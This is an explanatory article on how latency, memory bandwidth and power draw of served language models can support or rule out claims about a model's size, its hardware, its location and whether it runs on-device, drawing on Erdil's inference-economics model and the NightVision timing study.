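# Latency, power draw and hardware limits as evidence about where an AI system is running

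## How a served model uses time and power

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting it one piece at a time. Most people use these models over the internet by sending a question to a company such as OpenAI or Mistral, and machines in a data centre compute the answer. The company publishes little about the machines and often little about the model, but an outsider can time the answer. Chip makers publish how fast their products do arithmetic and read memory, so the outsider can compare the timing with what known hardware could achieve. With an assumption about power draw, the outsider can also estimate the energy used. People have used such figures to argue about the size of an undisclosed model, the chips it runs on, the country where those chips are and, occasionally, whether a company is running something it has not announced.

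The strength of these arguments depends on how a served model uses time and electricity. Most of this is ordinary engineering, and it is easiest to understand by following a single request.

### On the way to the chips

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. OpenAI's *Production best practices*, a guide for developers, divides a request into four steps: the network carries it to the server, the server processes the prompt, the server generates the answer, and the network carries the answer back. The guide leaves out the front-end server and the queue that a request passes through before it reaches the chips, and these can account for much of the wait.

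The network adds the round-trip time, which is how long a signal takes to reach the machine and return, plus a few further exchanges when the two ends set up an encrypted connection. Its share of the delay is easy to overestimate, even for someone who controls both machines. *Pre-Compiled Pipeline Shards for Distributed LLM Inference on Intel AI PC Fleets* (2026) describes a small model split across two PCs joined by Wi-Fi. The first instrumentation attributed 70% of the time to the network. A dedicated test put the network's share at 10%, or about 6 milliseconds per round trip. The rest of the time first attributed to the network was mostly one PC waiting for the other to finish computing.

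The front-end server checks the account, picks a machine and may screen the text. On Azure, Microsoft's cloud, classifier models check both prompt and answer for harmful content, and Microsoft's *Performance and latency* lists this filtering among the sources of delay. Then the request waits its turn. In *Mind the Delay* (2026), a paper on choosing between busy servers, predictions of the first token's arrival that ignored this wait and used only a server's prompt-processing speed were wrong by 85% on average. Also simulating the server's other work, which an outsider cannot see, reduced the error to 5%.

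These stages add up even for a trivial request. In April 2026, a customer asked on Microsoft's support forum whether three to four seconds was normal for the prompt "Say hi" on gpt-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. SRILAKSHMI C (2026), a moderator there, said this was normal for a pay-as-you-go account that receives each answer whole, and pointed to connection set-up, busy machines and routing to spare capacity in nearby regions, none of which depends on the model's size.

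This first wait is usually measured as the time to first token (TTFT), the delay between sending a request and receiving the first piece of the answer. Definitions differ on whether TTFT includes network time. In *Optimizing latency*, Groq, which makes its own chips for serving models, counts queueing and prompt processing in the TTFT but treats the network separately. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Scientific Paper Search* (2026) uses a client-side timer that starts just before the request is sent, so its TTFT includes network time, and this is the only kind an outsider can measure.

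### Prefill and decode

The chips run the model in two stages. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in one parallel pass and produces the first token of the answer. In decode, it produces the rest, normally one token per pass, because each new token depends on those before it. The average delay between successive tokens is called the time per output token. The total wait is roughly the time to first token (TTFT) plus the time per output token multiplied by the number of tokens in the answer.

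Decode usually takes most of a request's time. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6.12 billion requests to one hosting platform and found that total duration rose with the length of the answer, while time to first token (TTFT) rose mainly with the length of the prompt.

The two stages run into different hardware limits. A chip reads numbers from its memory while doing arithmetic on them, and whichever takes longer determines the speed. Most of the numbers it reads are parameters, which the model learned in training. Each parameter requires about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition. Which limit a stage reaches therefore depends on how many tokens share one reading of the parameters.

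*How fast can an LLM go?*, a blog post last revised in July 2026, works through the case of a model with 69.3 billion parameters, each stored in one byte, on two NVIDIA H100 chips. Based on their data-sheet figures, the chips can perform about 590 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so a pass must cover about 295 tokens before arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. A prompt of 1,024 tokens is well above that threshold, so arithmetic alone determines its prefill time of 36.6 milliseconds. In decode, 64 simultaneous users supply only one token each per pass. The arithmetic units are therefore idle most of the time, and memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can read from its memory each second, sets the time per pass at 12.75 milliseconds. These times are theoretical best cases. In the post's comparison with published benchmarks, most real systems reach 20 to 50% of the possible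 performance.

During decode, the chip reads a KV cache as well as the parameters. The cache stores intermediate results, called "keys" and "values", so that the server doesn't have to reprocess all the earlier text for each new token. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) likens it to a private notebook for each conversation, which gains one entry per token and which the chip rereads in full at every step. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026) gives the example of a 70-billion-parameter model with a prompt of about 128,000 tokens, whose cache fills roughly 40 gigabytes. Requests processed together can share each read of the parameters, but the chip still has to read a separate cache for each request.

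A server can also keep the cache for the opening of a prompt and reuse it when the same opening comes back, as happens at every turn of a long conversation. *Crossflow* (2026) points out that a long prompt with a cached opening may then need less prefill than a short new one, so prompt length is no longer a guide to the work done. In Nixon and colleagues' records, reuse cut the TTFT most on long prompts.

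Without such reuse, very long prompts take much longer to process. OpenAI tells developers in its guide that prompt tokens add little delay, which is fair for short prompts. In *The Real Cost of Context*, Krupp, Calatrava-Nicolas and colleagues (2026) sent prompts of 10,000 to 200,000 tokens to a Mistral model through the company's public interface. They began each prompt with random text to prevent cache reuse, then fitted a curve to the response times. By their fitted curve, the prompt accounts for about 0.2 seconds at 10,000 tokens and 14 seconds at 200,000. Twenty times the text takes some seventy times as long because prefill compares each token with every token before it.

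Arithmetic usually limits prefill, and memory bandwidth usually limits decode. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) criticizes researchers for mostly treating this division as a fixed assumption. Much current software processes pieces of one user's prefill in the same passes that decode for others, which uses idle arithmetic units and makes the division less clear. A large enough batch can also make arithmetic the limit for much of decode.

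### What the provider can change

The same model can run at very different speeds depending on its serving stack, which is the hardware, software and settings the provider chooses for running it.

Batch size, the number of requests a machine processes together, probably matters most. *LLM Inference Performance Engineering*, by Agarwal, Qureshi and colleagues, reports tests of a 7-billion-parameter model on a single NVIDIA A100, a chip one generation older than the H100. At a batch size of 64, the chip processed fourteen times as many requests per second as it did one at a time, but each request took four times as long. The model and chip are old by now, but a provider can still make answers cheaper by using larger batches, which makes each user wait longer.

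Quantisation means storing parameters in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 8 halves the data that each decode pass fetches, but may make the answers worse. Tensor parallelism splits a model across several chips, which read their portions simultaneously but must then exchange results. The gains shrink quickly as chips are added. In tests by Agarwal and colleagues, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 took 154 milliseconds to produce a first token on four A100s and 114 on eight. This is partly because each exchange adds a fixed delay. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* puts the delay at 30 microseconds for one common method on an H100 machine, even when the chips have only a single byte to share.

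A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its stored parameters for each token, so it has two sizes. Its total parameters determine how much memory it fills, and its active parameters, those used for a given token, roughly determine how much computation that token takes. The Mistral model that Krupp and colleagues timed has 119 billion total parameters and 6 billion active ones. An estimate of about 6 billion based on its speed could therefore be correct even if its data sheet says 119 billion.

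In speculative decoding, a process that uses little compute drafts several tokens, and the main model checks them all in one pass. Epoch AI estimates that this can double the speed of a large model with no loss of quality. Because one pass may yield several tokens, the time a user measures between tokens no longer shows how long the chip takes for each pass.

### Energy, and whose energy it is

Krupp and colleagues also ran the Mistral model on their own machines and measured the energy each request used. Energy is power multiplied by time, but a chip's power draw changes as it works. They therefore logged the draw throughout each request, multiplied the average power in each short interval by the interval's length, and added up the results.

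On a shared machine, the harder part is deciding how much of the total energy belongs to one user. Doubleword's *The case for disaggregated LLM serving* assigns each request the duration of a decode pass divided by the batch size. Suppose the two H100s from the worked example together draw a round 1,000 watts. An answer of 1,024 tokens takes 13 seconds, during which the chips use about 3.6 watt-hours. But they are serving 64 people, so each answer's share is under 0.06 watt-hours. Multiplying the user's wait by the machine's power would overestimate that share by a factor of 64, and providers rarely publish the batch size needed to correct the error. Even the equal split is a convention, since a request with a long KV cache takes up more of every pass than one with a short cache.

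### Four meanings of "where"

"Where is it running?" can mean at least four things, and timing bears on them unequally.

An AI system can run on the user's own device or on a remote machine, and speed is poor evidence of which. Agarwal and colleagues note that at 4 bits per parameter even the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 runs on a MacBook. Switching off the network is a better test. A program that still answers is running locally, but one that stops may also be local and only have failed to check its licence.

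"Where" an AI system is running can mean what kind of hardware it is running on. Prefill speed and time per output token give more direct evidence about this than about other senses of "where", but they always depend on the provider's choices about batching and other aspects of serving too.

"Where a system is running" can mean its physical location. Round-trip time is the useful measurement for this because it depends on distance and cabling and hardly at all on the model. But the machine that returns the signal may be a front-end server, with the chips in another building or region.

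The question can also be whether the model is the one advertised. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) compared providers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and host. Prices for popular models mostly stayed within 5% of the official rate, but time to first token (TTFT) and speed varied widely between providers of the same model and drifted over the weeks after launch. The researchers work for the company whose service collected the data and which sells routing between providers, so they have an interest in finding such differences. They caution, however, that a provider's label does not prove that the parameters are the original ones, since the provider may have quantised or retrained them. An odd speed does not prove a substitution either, because copies of the genuine model also vary this much.

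A single reading depends on both the hardware and the model, so it is hard to identify either one from it. Agarwal and colleagues illustrate one of their formulas with a 7-billion-parameter model that takes 14 milliseconds per token on a machine using half its memory bandwidth, as a busy or badly tuned server might. The 69.3-billion-parameter model on two H100s takes 12.75 milliseconds. Both figures are calculated, but a user of either system would see 70 to 80 tokens a second, even though one model is about ten times the size of the other. The TTFT does not obviously help to distinguish them. The 7-billion-parameter model that Agarwal and colleagues tested took 46 milliseconds on one A100 for a 512-token prompt, while the larger model would theoretically take 36.6 milliseconds for a prompt twice as long, and a slow network connection would hide the difference.

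Energy makes the ambiguity worse. If the small model has one chip and one user, each token uses 14 milliseconds of chip time. The large model uses two chips for 12.75 milliseconds but serves 64 users in that time, so each token uses 0.4 milliseconds of chip time, about a thirty-fifth as much. Krupp and colleagues likewise warn, about their own estimates, that similar timing can come from different hardware, power draw or serving arrangements.

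## What hardware limits can rule out

A system's speed can be consistent with many combinations of model and machine, but it rules out some. A chip can't read its memory faster than its published rate, and a model that writes one token at a time has to read a certain amount of data for each token. Dividing the rate by that amount gives the maximum speed in tokens per second. If someone claims a higher speed, they are wrong about the model, the machine or the method.

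### The bandwidth ceiling

The simplest case is one user on one chip, without speculative decoding. The chip reads the active parameters and the KV cache once per token, so:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ (bytes of active parameters + bytes of KV cache)

The formula leaves out arithmetic because memory bandwidth is by far the tighter limit for a single user.

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. If it has 70 billion parameters stored at 8 bits (one byte) each, generating a token requires reading 70 gigabytes from memory. A laptop that reads 100 gigabytes a second can therefore produce at most 1.4 tokens a second, while an H100, which reads 3.35 terabytes a second, can produce at most about 48.

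The cache hardly matters in a short conversation. In the example from *How fast can an LLM go?*, the cache of a model this size grows by about 164 kilobytes per token, so 1,536 tokens add only a quarter of a gigabyte. After 50,000 tokens it reaches 8 gigabytes, and the H100's ceiling drops to 43 tokens a second. The growth also depends on the model's design. Epoch AI puts it at 360 kilobytes per token for Mistral Large 2, a dense model of 123 billion parameters, and at 60 for DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model. An outsider who doesn't know the design can safely leave the cache out, because doing so only raises the calculated ceiling, and a ceiling that is too high never rules out a true claim.

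Systems normally generate tokens more slowly than the hardware ceiling, so a shortfall needs no explanation. Epoch AI assumes that an H100 sustains only 75% of its advertised bandwidth, which would reduce 48 tokens a second to 36 before any other losses.

### Room in memory

A machine also has to hold the whole model, so the model's total number of parameters matters. The ceilings below are calculated with the formula above, excluding the cache.

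| Model | Read per token | Memory needed | Ceiling, laptop at 100 GB/s | Ceiling, one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 8 billion, 8 bits | 8 GB | 8 GB | 12.5 tokens/s | 419 tokens/s |
| Dense, 70 billion, 8 bits | 70 GB | 70 GB | 1.4 tokens/s | 48 tokens/s |
| Dense, 70 billion, 4 bits | 35 GB | 35 GB | 2.9 tokens/s | 96 tokens/s |
| Mixture of experts, 119 billion total, 6 billion active, 8 bits | 6 GB | 119 GB | 17 tokens/s | does not fit in 80 GB |
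| The same at 4 bits | 3 GB | 60 GB | 33 tokens/s | 1,117 tokens/s |

The mixture-of-experts rows use the parameter counts of the Mistral model that Krupp and colleagues timed. At 4 bits, the model needs 60 gigabytes, so a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory can't hold it, even though the laptop's bandwidth would be enough to run it faster than most people read.

A model that doesn't fit in memory can still run, because software can leave parameters on the disk and read them as they are needed for each token. The disk's speed then replaces the memory's in the formula. At 5 gigabytes a second, a good speed for a laptop disk, reading 3 gigabytes per token allows fewer than two tokens a second. Keeping the most used parameters in memory would speed this up somewhat.

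A shared server loses part of the advantage of a mixture of experts because different users' tokens need different blocks of parameters, called "experts". Epoch AI estimates the share of expert parameters read in each pass as 1 − (1 − 1/s)^b, where one expert in s is active for each token and b is the batch size. With one expert in 32 active and 64 users, the server reads 87% of the expert parameters in every pass. The formula assumes that experts are chosen at random, which is only approximately true of real models. A ceiling based on active parameters still holds for such a server, but the server will run well below it.

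### Erdil's model of many chips

Commercial services usually spread a large model over several chips. The chips' combined bandwidth limits how fast the group can read the model, but this limit is so high that it rules out very little. For example, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a group of 128 of OpenAI's Jalapeño chips could in principle read a trillion-parameter model stored at 4 bits more than 2,000 times a second, and actual performance is far lower.

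Ege Erdil's 2025 model of inference economics, described in the Epoch AI paper, explains most of the gap. Erdil divides the time for one pass into arithmetic, memory reading, communication between chips, and latency, here meaning the fixed delay in starting any operation, however small. Erdil counts only the longer of arithmetic and memory reading, then adds the communication time, since a chip mostly has to wait for the others' results before continuing.

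A simplified version shows what happens as the number of chips grows:

time per token = layers × exchanges per layer × delay per exchange + bytes of parameters ÷ (number of chips × bandwidth per chip)

A model computes in successive stages called layers, and when it is split across chips in the usual way, the chips exchange results about four times per layer. Adding chips shortens the time spent reading the model's weights from memory but lengthens each exchange, because more chips take part. Beyond some number, adding chips makes the service slower, however much the provider spends. In Erdil's full model, a 70-billion-parameter Llama at 8 bits on H100s runs fastest on 24 chips, at 152 tokens a second. Dividing the combined memory bandwidth of those chips by Llama's 70 gigabytes of weights would give 1,150 tokens a second.

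At the best number of chips, the time per token is roughly proportional to (number of layers)^(2/3) × (size of the parameters / bandwidth)^(1/3), so eight times the bandwidth only doubles the speed. In dense models, the number of layers grows roughly as the fourth root of the parameter count, so the time per token grows roughly as the square root of the parameter count (2/3 × 1/4 + 1/3 = 1/2).

Both rules fit the evidence Erdil had. Google's best times for three versions of its PaLM model, with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, were 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token, so time per token grew roughly with the square root of model size. Groq's chips had about 24 times the bandwidth of an H100, but the fastest Groq services were only two to three times as fast as the fastest on NVIDIA hardware. This roughly fits speed growing with the cube root of bandwidth, since the cube root of 24 is 2.9.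 Erdil warns against reading too much into the square-root rule, because it leaves out several effects that seem to cancel out by chance.

Few providers run models at top speed, because it is expensive. Erdil's program searches combinations of chip count and batch size for the fastest at each cost per token. For Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model, the fastest setup produces 122 tokens a second on 48 chips. A setup that Erdil thinks customers would prefer produces 61 tokens a second on eight chips shared by 58 users, at $1.31 per million tokens. The same model on the same type of chip can therefore differ twofold in speed for commercial reasons alone, so estimates of a model's size from its speed, such as Epoch AI's for GPT-4o, have to allow for this.

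Epoch AI calculates that an H100 needs 24 milliseconds to read its whole 80-gigabyte memory once, which limits it to about 42 tokens a second if every token requires a full read. A smaller model can run faster. An 8-billion-parameter model at 8 bits fills a tenth of the memory and could run ten times as fast. Erdil uses the 42-token figure to work out when memory capacity matters. If a service on H100s runs faster than that without speculative decoding, each chip must be reading less than its full memory for each token. More memory wouldn't make such a service faster, so the provider has no reason to split the model's layers across a chain of chips just to gain room. An outsider can use the figure to rule out only a narrow claim, that a single H100 whose memory is full of parameters needed for every token produces 60 tokens a second by ordinary decoding.

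### Ways past the simple ceiling

On a single chip, quantisation raises the ceiling in proportion to the reduction in bits, as the two 70-billion rows of the table show. It helps less across several chips, because exchanging data between them takes as long as before. In the setups that Erdil's model selects for the 70-billion-parameter Llama, going from 16 bits to 8 and then to 4 raises the speed from 83 tokens a second to 99 and then 122, while the number of chips falls from 13 to 7 and then 4. Providers don't always publish the precision they use. If an outsider knows only that it lies between 4 and 16 bits, the number of parameters represented by a given amount of data read from memory could vary by a factor of four.

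With speculative decoding, the ceiling applies to the large model's passes per second rather than to tokens per second. Suppose an 8-billion-parameter model drafts five tokens for the 70-billion-parameter one to check, both at 8 bits on one H100, which has just enough memory for the pair. If each draft token has an 80% chance of being accepted, Epoch AI's formula gives an average of (1 − 0.8⁵) ÷ (1 − 0.8), or about 3.4 tokens per round. Drafting takes 12 milliseconds and checking takes 21, so the system produces about 102 tokens a second, about twice the chip's supposed maximum of 48. Epoch AI measured acceptance rates of 70 to 90% for pairs of Llama models, so 80% is realistic.

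Some chips avoid the slow reading altogether by keeping the parameters in memory on the processor itself. An H100 keeps them in memory stacks beside the processor. On-processor memory is much faster but takes up space on the silicon, so there is little of it. Cerebras, an American chip maker, makes room for more by making a single chip out of a whole silicon wafer. Its *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (2026) reports 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory per wafer and says that a large model occupies several wafers, with successive layers on each.

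In August 2026, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a service on Cerebras hardware that ran GPT-5.6 Sol, then the company's most capable model, at up to 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times the standard speed. Someone who assumed a single H100 would conclude from 750 tokens a second that the model reads at most 4.5 gigabytes per token, but the standard speed, about 54 tokens a second, would put the limit for the same model at 62 gigabytes. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* offers a middle speed of up to 2.5 times the standard rate. The speeds are the companies' own figures, though customers can check them with a timer.

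Even very large models can reach such speeds if the provider uses enough wafers. VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* describes Kimi K2.6, a mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters, running at close to 1,000 tokens a second on Cerebras hardware with speculative decoding. In a test by Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI services, a 500-token response from the model took 5.6 seconds. Generating 500 tokens at the advertised speed takes only half a second, so the other five seconds presumably went on the wait for the first token and on reasoning text not counted in the 500. A tester who wants to compare a service's speed with a bandwidth limit should therefore time the gaps between tokens, not the whole response.

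NVIDIA now sells a chip of this kind, based on technology from Groq. Each chip holds about half a gigabyte, so Tom's Hardware estimates that a 31-billion-parameter model at 8 bits needs about 62 of them just for its parameters. Artificial Analysis measured 3,431 tokens a second on Gemma 4 31B, a dense Google model, about four times the speed of the next fastest public service. The comparison favors the new chip because it handled one request at a time on a private connection, while the other services were serving the public. NVIDIA's on-stage demonstration reached 10,996 tokens a second, a figure the company's speaker called "self-reported".

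Taalas, a Canadian start-up, goes further and builds the model's parameters into the chip's circuits, so there is no stored copy to read from memory. Taalas says its first chip, which can only run Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, generates 17,000 tokens a second per user. CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator delivers up to 17,000 tokens/s* (2026) reports 15,000 to 16,000 on ordinary questions in the public demonstration, by the demo's own counter. A request for a 100-page book produced only an outline, in 0.064 seconds. The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1*, written by a contractor for Taalas, gives about 2,000 tokens a second for the same model on Cerebras chips and 600 on Groq's. It also says the Taalas version gives clearly worse answers, because it stores its parameters in only 3 to 6 bits. That low precision can't explain the speed, because even at 3 bits throughout,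 the ceiling for this model on an H100 would be about 1,100 tokens a second.

So an answer that seems impossibly fast may only mean that the tester wrongly assumed an ordinary chip, and its speed doesn't identify the special chip used. OpenAI later extended its Ultrafast service to a newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, at up to 350 tokens a second and six times the standard price, according to Exame's *OpenAI lança GPT-6.1 Sol* (2026). The research firm SemiAnalysis claimed that this version runs on NVIDIA's graphics chips, not Cerebras hardware, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Cerebras stock hits post-IPO low* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that Cerebras was "a close partner", which leaves the question open. If SemiAnalysis is right, OpenAI has sold Ultrafast service on two quite different kinds of hardware.

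A single answer can come from both NVIDIA and Cerebras hardware. Investing News Network's *Cerebras and NVIDIA Collaborate to Accelerate Agentic Inference* announces a system in which NVIDIA chips do the prefill and Cerebras chips do the decode. The time to first token (TTFT) then reflects NVIDIA's hardware, and the time per output token reflects Cerebras's.

### Claims that an assistant runs on a phone or laptop

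Speed and hardware limits are useful for testing a claim that an assistant runs on a phone only if the claim also specifies the model or its size, since a small enough model will run on almost anything.

Suppose an app's maker says that it runs a dense 70-billion-parameter model on a phone, and the app produces 30 tokens a second. An expensive phone might plausibly have 12 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 70 gigabytes a second. The claim as stated is then false, because even at 4 bits the model needs 35 gigabytes, about three times the phone's memory. Even if the model did fit, the phone could read it only twice a second. Speculative decoding would have to produce 15 tokens from every pass to reach 30 tokens a second, far more than the drafts in Epoch AI's tests would allow.

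But the same phone could write 30 tokens a second with a smaller model. At that speed it can read 2.3 gigabytes per token, enough for between 4 and 5 billion active parameters at 4 bits, and a dense model of that size fits easily in its memory. So the system may still be running on the phone, even if the maker is wrong about which model it uses. Some expensive laptops have far more memory than others and read it several times faster than the 100 gigabytes a second in the table, so the tester has to look up the exact machine.

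Storage offers a simple check as well. A 4-billion-parameter model at 4 bits takes up 2 gigabytes, so an app that has downloaded only 200 megabytes doesn't contain one. It could still be using a model that came with the phone's operating system.

Battery draw is a rougher guide. If writing text adds 5 watts to the phone's consumption, ten minutes of continuous output uses 0.8 watt-hours, or between 5 and 6% of the battery. The tester can compare the battery drop with that from ten minutes of scrolling through finished text at the same screen brightness. If the two drops are equal, the model probably isn't running on the phone. A larger drop while writing is weaker evidence that it is, because the radio also uses power, especially where the signal is poor. Most phones show the charge only in whole percentage points, so the session has to be long.

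Power draw can rule out some claims that bandwidth can't. A phone with a model built into its circuits, as in the Taalas chip, would not be subject to the bandwidth limit. However, Taalas lists its demonstrator with a 2.5-kilowatt server, which would drain the phone's battery in about 22 seconds. This rules out running the current product in a phone, but not the general approach, because a single slower chip would need much less power.

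Cutting the network connection is a more direct test than any of these calculations. The tester switches off mobile data, Wi-Fi and Bluetooth, then asks a new question, since the app may have stored answers to old ones. Wi-Fi and Bluetooth have to be off because a "local" assistant may be running on a computer in the next room. If a sensible answer appears, something on the device generated it, and this is stronger positive evidence than any speed measurement can give.

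If an app still answers questions when the phone is disconnected, that is evidence only about where the model runs while the phone is disconnected. An app can use a large remote model when it has a connection and a small local one when it doesn't. It can also answer easy questions on the phone and send hard ones to a remote model. Either app would still answer offline, even if most of the answers its user has seen came from a data centre.

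To detect a fallback model, the tester can give the app the same prompts with and without a connection, including some long documents and difficult problems. If reconnecting raises the speed from 25 tokens a second to 90, a remote machine has probably taken over. Equal speeds don't rule out a remote machine, since a server can send text at any pace. Most assistants vary their wording at random, so the tester should compare how many of the difficult problems the app solves with and without a connection, rather than the wording of single answers. The tester can also record the network traffic. If the app answers a question about a 50-page document while connected and sends almost nothing, the phone produced the answer. Heavy traffic is harder to interpret because the app may be sending usage records or backing up files.

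### Refuting a setup without identifying the true one

If a tester knows only that a service writes 30 tokens a second to a single user, they can rule out four of the five models in the table on the 100-gigabyte-a-second laptop, provided that the models use ordinary decoding. That leaves the 4-bit mixture of experts on a laptop with enough memory, every model that fits on the H100, and all the setups that the table omits, such as larger models on several chips or a very fast chip slowed down by sharing it among many users. A more precise timer wouldn't shorten the list much, since any setup with a higher maximum speed can also run at 30 tokens a second. Similarly, because of the speed of light, the tester can use a quick reply to rule out remote machines, but not to tell nearby ones apart.

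Refuting a claimed setup shows only that some part of it is wrong, possibly a part that nobody had stated. Epoch AI met this problem with Llama 3 70B. The leading provider offered a better combination of speed and price than Erdil's model allowed on H100s, even at 8 bits per parameter. The AI model's identity wasn't in doubt, and Epoch AI suggested that the provider was using speculative decoding, which would bring the figures back within the limit, rather than concluding that it had secret hardware. Epoch AI also mentioned that the provider might have written faster software for the exchanges between chips. The speed and price were not enough to determine which explanation was right.

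## Laboratory tests of recovering a model's architecture from timing and power

A single speed measurement fits too many combinations of model and machine to identify either. A tester can learn more by lengthening the prompt and measuring how the wait grows, because that growth depends on the model's internal design. In *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this growth, in a method they call NightVision, to estimate the depth and parameter count of open-weight models, whose true designs they could look up.

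### Depth from the cost of long prompts

NightVision relies on an approximation for the time a model takes over a long prompt:

T ≈ βLℓ²d + α

Here T is the time to first token (TTFT), L is the number of layers (the model's depth) and ℓ is the number of tokens in the prompt. The hidden dimension, d, is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token between layers. α is the sum of fixed delays. β is the time a given chip and its software need per unit of work, and the tester has to find it by timing models of known design.

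The square comes from attention, the step that compares tokens with each other and makes long prompts slow. Each comparison involves all d numbers. Layers also process every token separately, which takes time proportional to ℓd². In short prompts this takes longer than attention, so the formula works only for long prompts. By the researchers' rule of thumb, attention starts to dominate at about 16,000 tokens in Llama 3.1 8B, a dense model with 32 layers and a hidden dimension of 4,096.

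Suppose a tester times known models with a given hidden dimension on one machine and finds that each layer adds 16 milliseconds to the response time when the prompt grows from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens. A service running a model with the same hidden dimension takes 512 milliseconds longer on the longer prompt. If the service uses the same kind of machine, its model has 512 ÷ 16 = 32 layers. Fixed delays cancel because they add the same time to both prompts.

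The parameter count then follows, if the model has roughly the proportions of Llama 3 8B:

P ≈ 2Vd + 13Ld²

V is the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary. The term 2Vd counts the parameters that turn tokens into numbers and back, and 13Ld² counts those in the layers. For Llama 3.1 8B, with a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, the formula gives 8.03 billion parameters. This is correct, as expected, because the 13 comes from Llama's proportions.

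The timing gives only the product of the depth L and the hidden dimension d, so the tester also needs to know d to find the depth. NightVision estimates d separately, from the probabilities that some services report with each token. This typically takes about 400 billion tokens, while the timing takes 10 million. At a dollar per million tokens, that is $400,000 for d and $10 for the timing. If the estimate of d is 23% too low, the average size of error in the tests, the depth comes out 30% too high.

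### How close the estimates came

The researchers tested 32 open models with between 135 million and 30 billion parameters. To measure timing, they ran each model on a single NVIDIA chip, which handled one request at a time and returned one token per request. They sent 100 requests at each prompt length, left out the extreme times and averaged the rest.

For models with 3 billion or more parameters, the estimates of depth and parameter count were off by about 53% on average, even though the researchers supplied the true hidden dimension. For an 8-billion-parameter model, an error of that size means an estimate of about 4 or 12 billion. For smaller models, the error was often over 100%. Ellis and colleagues think this is because prefill accounts for too little of a small model's response time.

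Some results were much better than the average. For Qwen2.5-7B, the estimated depth was off by 16% and the parameter count by 14%. For OLMo-3-7B, the errors were 20% and 18%. Granite 3.0 8B was among the worst cases because it accepts only 4,096 tokens, while attention would start to dominate at nearly 15,000 by the rule of thumb.

When the researchers used their own estimate of the hidden dimension, the average error was about 25% for depth and 65% for parameter count. The depth error was oddly lower with less information, probably because the averages cover different selections of models, so 53% is only a rough measure of the method's accuracy.

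An outsider facing an undisclosed model would probably do worse. The researchers chose prompt lengths to suit each model's design and used the model's actual proportions in the parameter formula when they had them. They also switched off the Qwen models' reasoning mode. A commercial service may generate hidden reasoning before its first visible token, which adds a delay that the formula leaves out.

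The range of model sizes also limits the results. The only models in the test set with more than about 8 billion parameters were two versions of a 30-billion-parameter mixture of experts. Accuracy improved with size within this range, which is encouraging for the method, but the experiments didn't include a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, which runs on many chips at once.

### Why more measurements hardly help

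Repeating a measurement averages out random variation, such as a brief network delay. In these tests, a few requests at each length were enough to give an accurate slope, so the researchers fixed the timing budget at 10 million tokens. The remaining error is mostly systematic and comes from using a β that is wrong for the model or the machine.

In the example above, the tester assumed that each layer adds 16 milliseconds. Suppose the service runs on an older chip that does this work half as fast. The longer prompt then takes 1,024 milliseconds more instead of 512, and the tester infers 64 layers instead of 32. The parameter formula then gives 15 billion parameters for a model that has 8 billion. If the provider instead splits the model across two chips and nearly halves the time, the tester infers about 16 layers and 4.5 billion parameters. Sending 100,000 requests instead of 100 would only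 make the tester more confident in the wrong number. The same problem affects energy estimates that match a remote service to a local setup by timing.

Ellis and colleagues tried to correct for hardware differences by timing models on both an H200 and an A100, two NVIDIA chips of different generations, and using the ratio of the overall speeds to convert from one to the other. The average error stayed at about 50%, similar to the error on a single type of chip, so the correction worked reasonably well and most of the remaining error probably comes from differences between the models. But the method requires timing a set of models on the target machine. A customer of a commercial service would have to find other models that the provider runs on the same hardware with the same settings, and would rarely know whether they had succeeded. The fit used for the conversion also ignores depth, so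 if the models on one machine are deeper on average than those on the other, the ratio will make that machine's hardware seem slower than it is.

A model's design can change the slope, as it does in the Qwen 3.5 family. Many of this family's layers replace full attention with a substitute whose computation grows in proportion to the prompt's length instead of its square, so only the remaining layers contribute to the ℓ² term. If one layer in four used full attention, for example, a 32-layer model would look as if it had 8. Ellis and colleagues fitted a separate line for this family and suggest that a tester could identify the family first. This would help with a known family, but a company's undisclosed model may have a design that nobody outside the company has timed.

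The parameter formula can underestimate the total size of a mixture-of-experts model. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers, a hidden dimension of 2,048 and a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens. Putting these true values into the formula with Llama's proportions gives 3.2 billion parameters, which is close to the model's 3.4 billion active parameters but only about a tenth of its 30.5 billion total. Better timing wouldn't correct the estimate, because the time spent on attention doesn't depend on how many experts each layer stores. Estimating the total would require other evidence, such as how many obscure facts the model knows.

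The researchers say they haven't tested the timing estimates on mixture-of-experts deployments or in varied serving environments. Both matter for commercial services, where requests queue and share forward passes. The researchers also built their prompts by repeating a fixed passage, which a commercial server might process partly from its cache.

### Identifying the chip from its answers

Choosing β would be easier if the tester knew which chip a service used. Some researchers have tried to identify the chip from the content of the answers rather than their timing.

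Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of the steps can change the result. *Hardware and Software Platform Inference* (Zhang, Foerster and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this by rounding to whole numbers after each addition. Adding 100.4 and 0.4 gives 101, and adding 0.5 to that gives 102. Starting with 0.4 and 0.5 gives 1, and adding 100.4 to that gives 101. Different chips and programs order their additions differently, which leaves small but consistent differences in a model's output.

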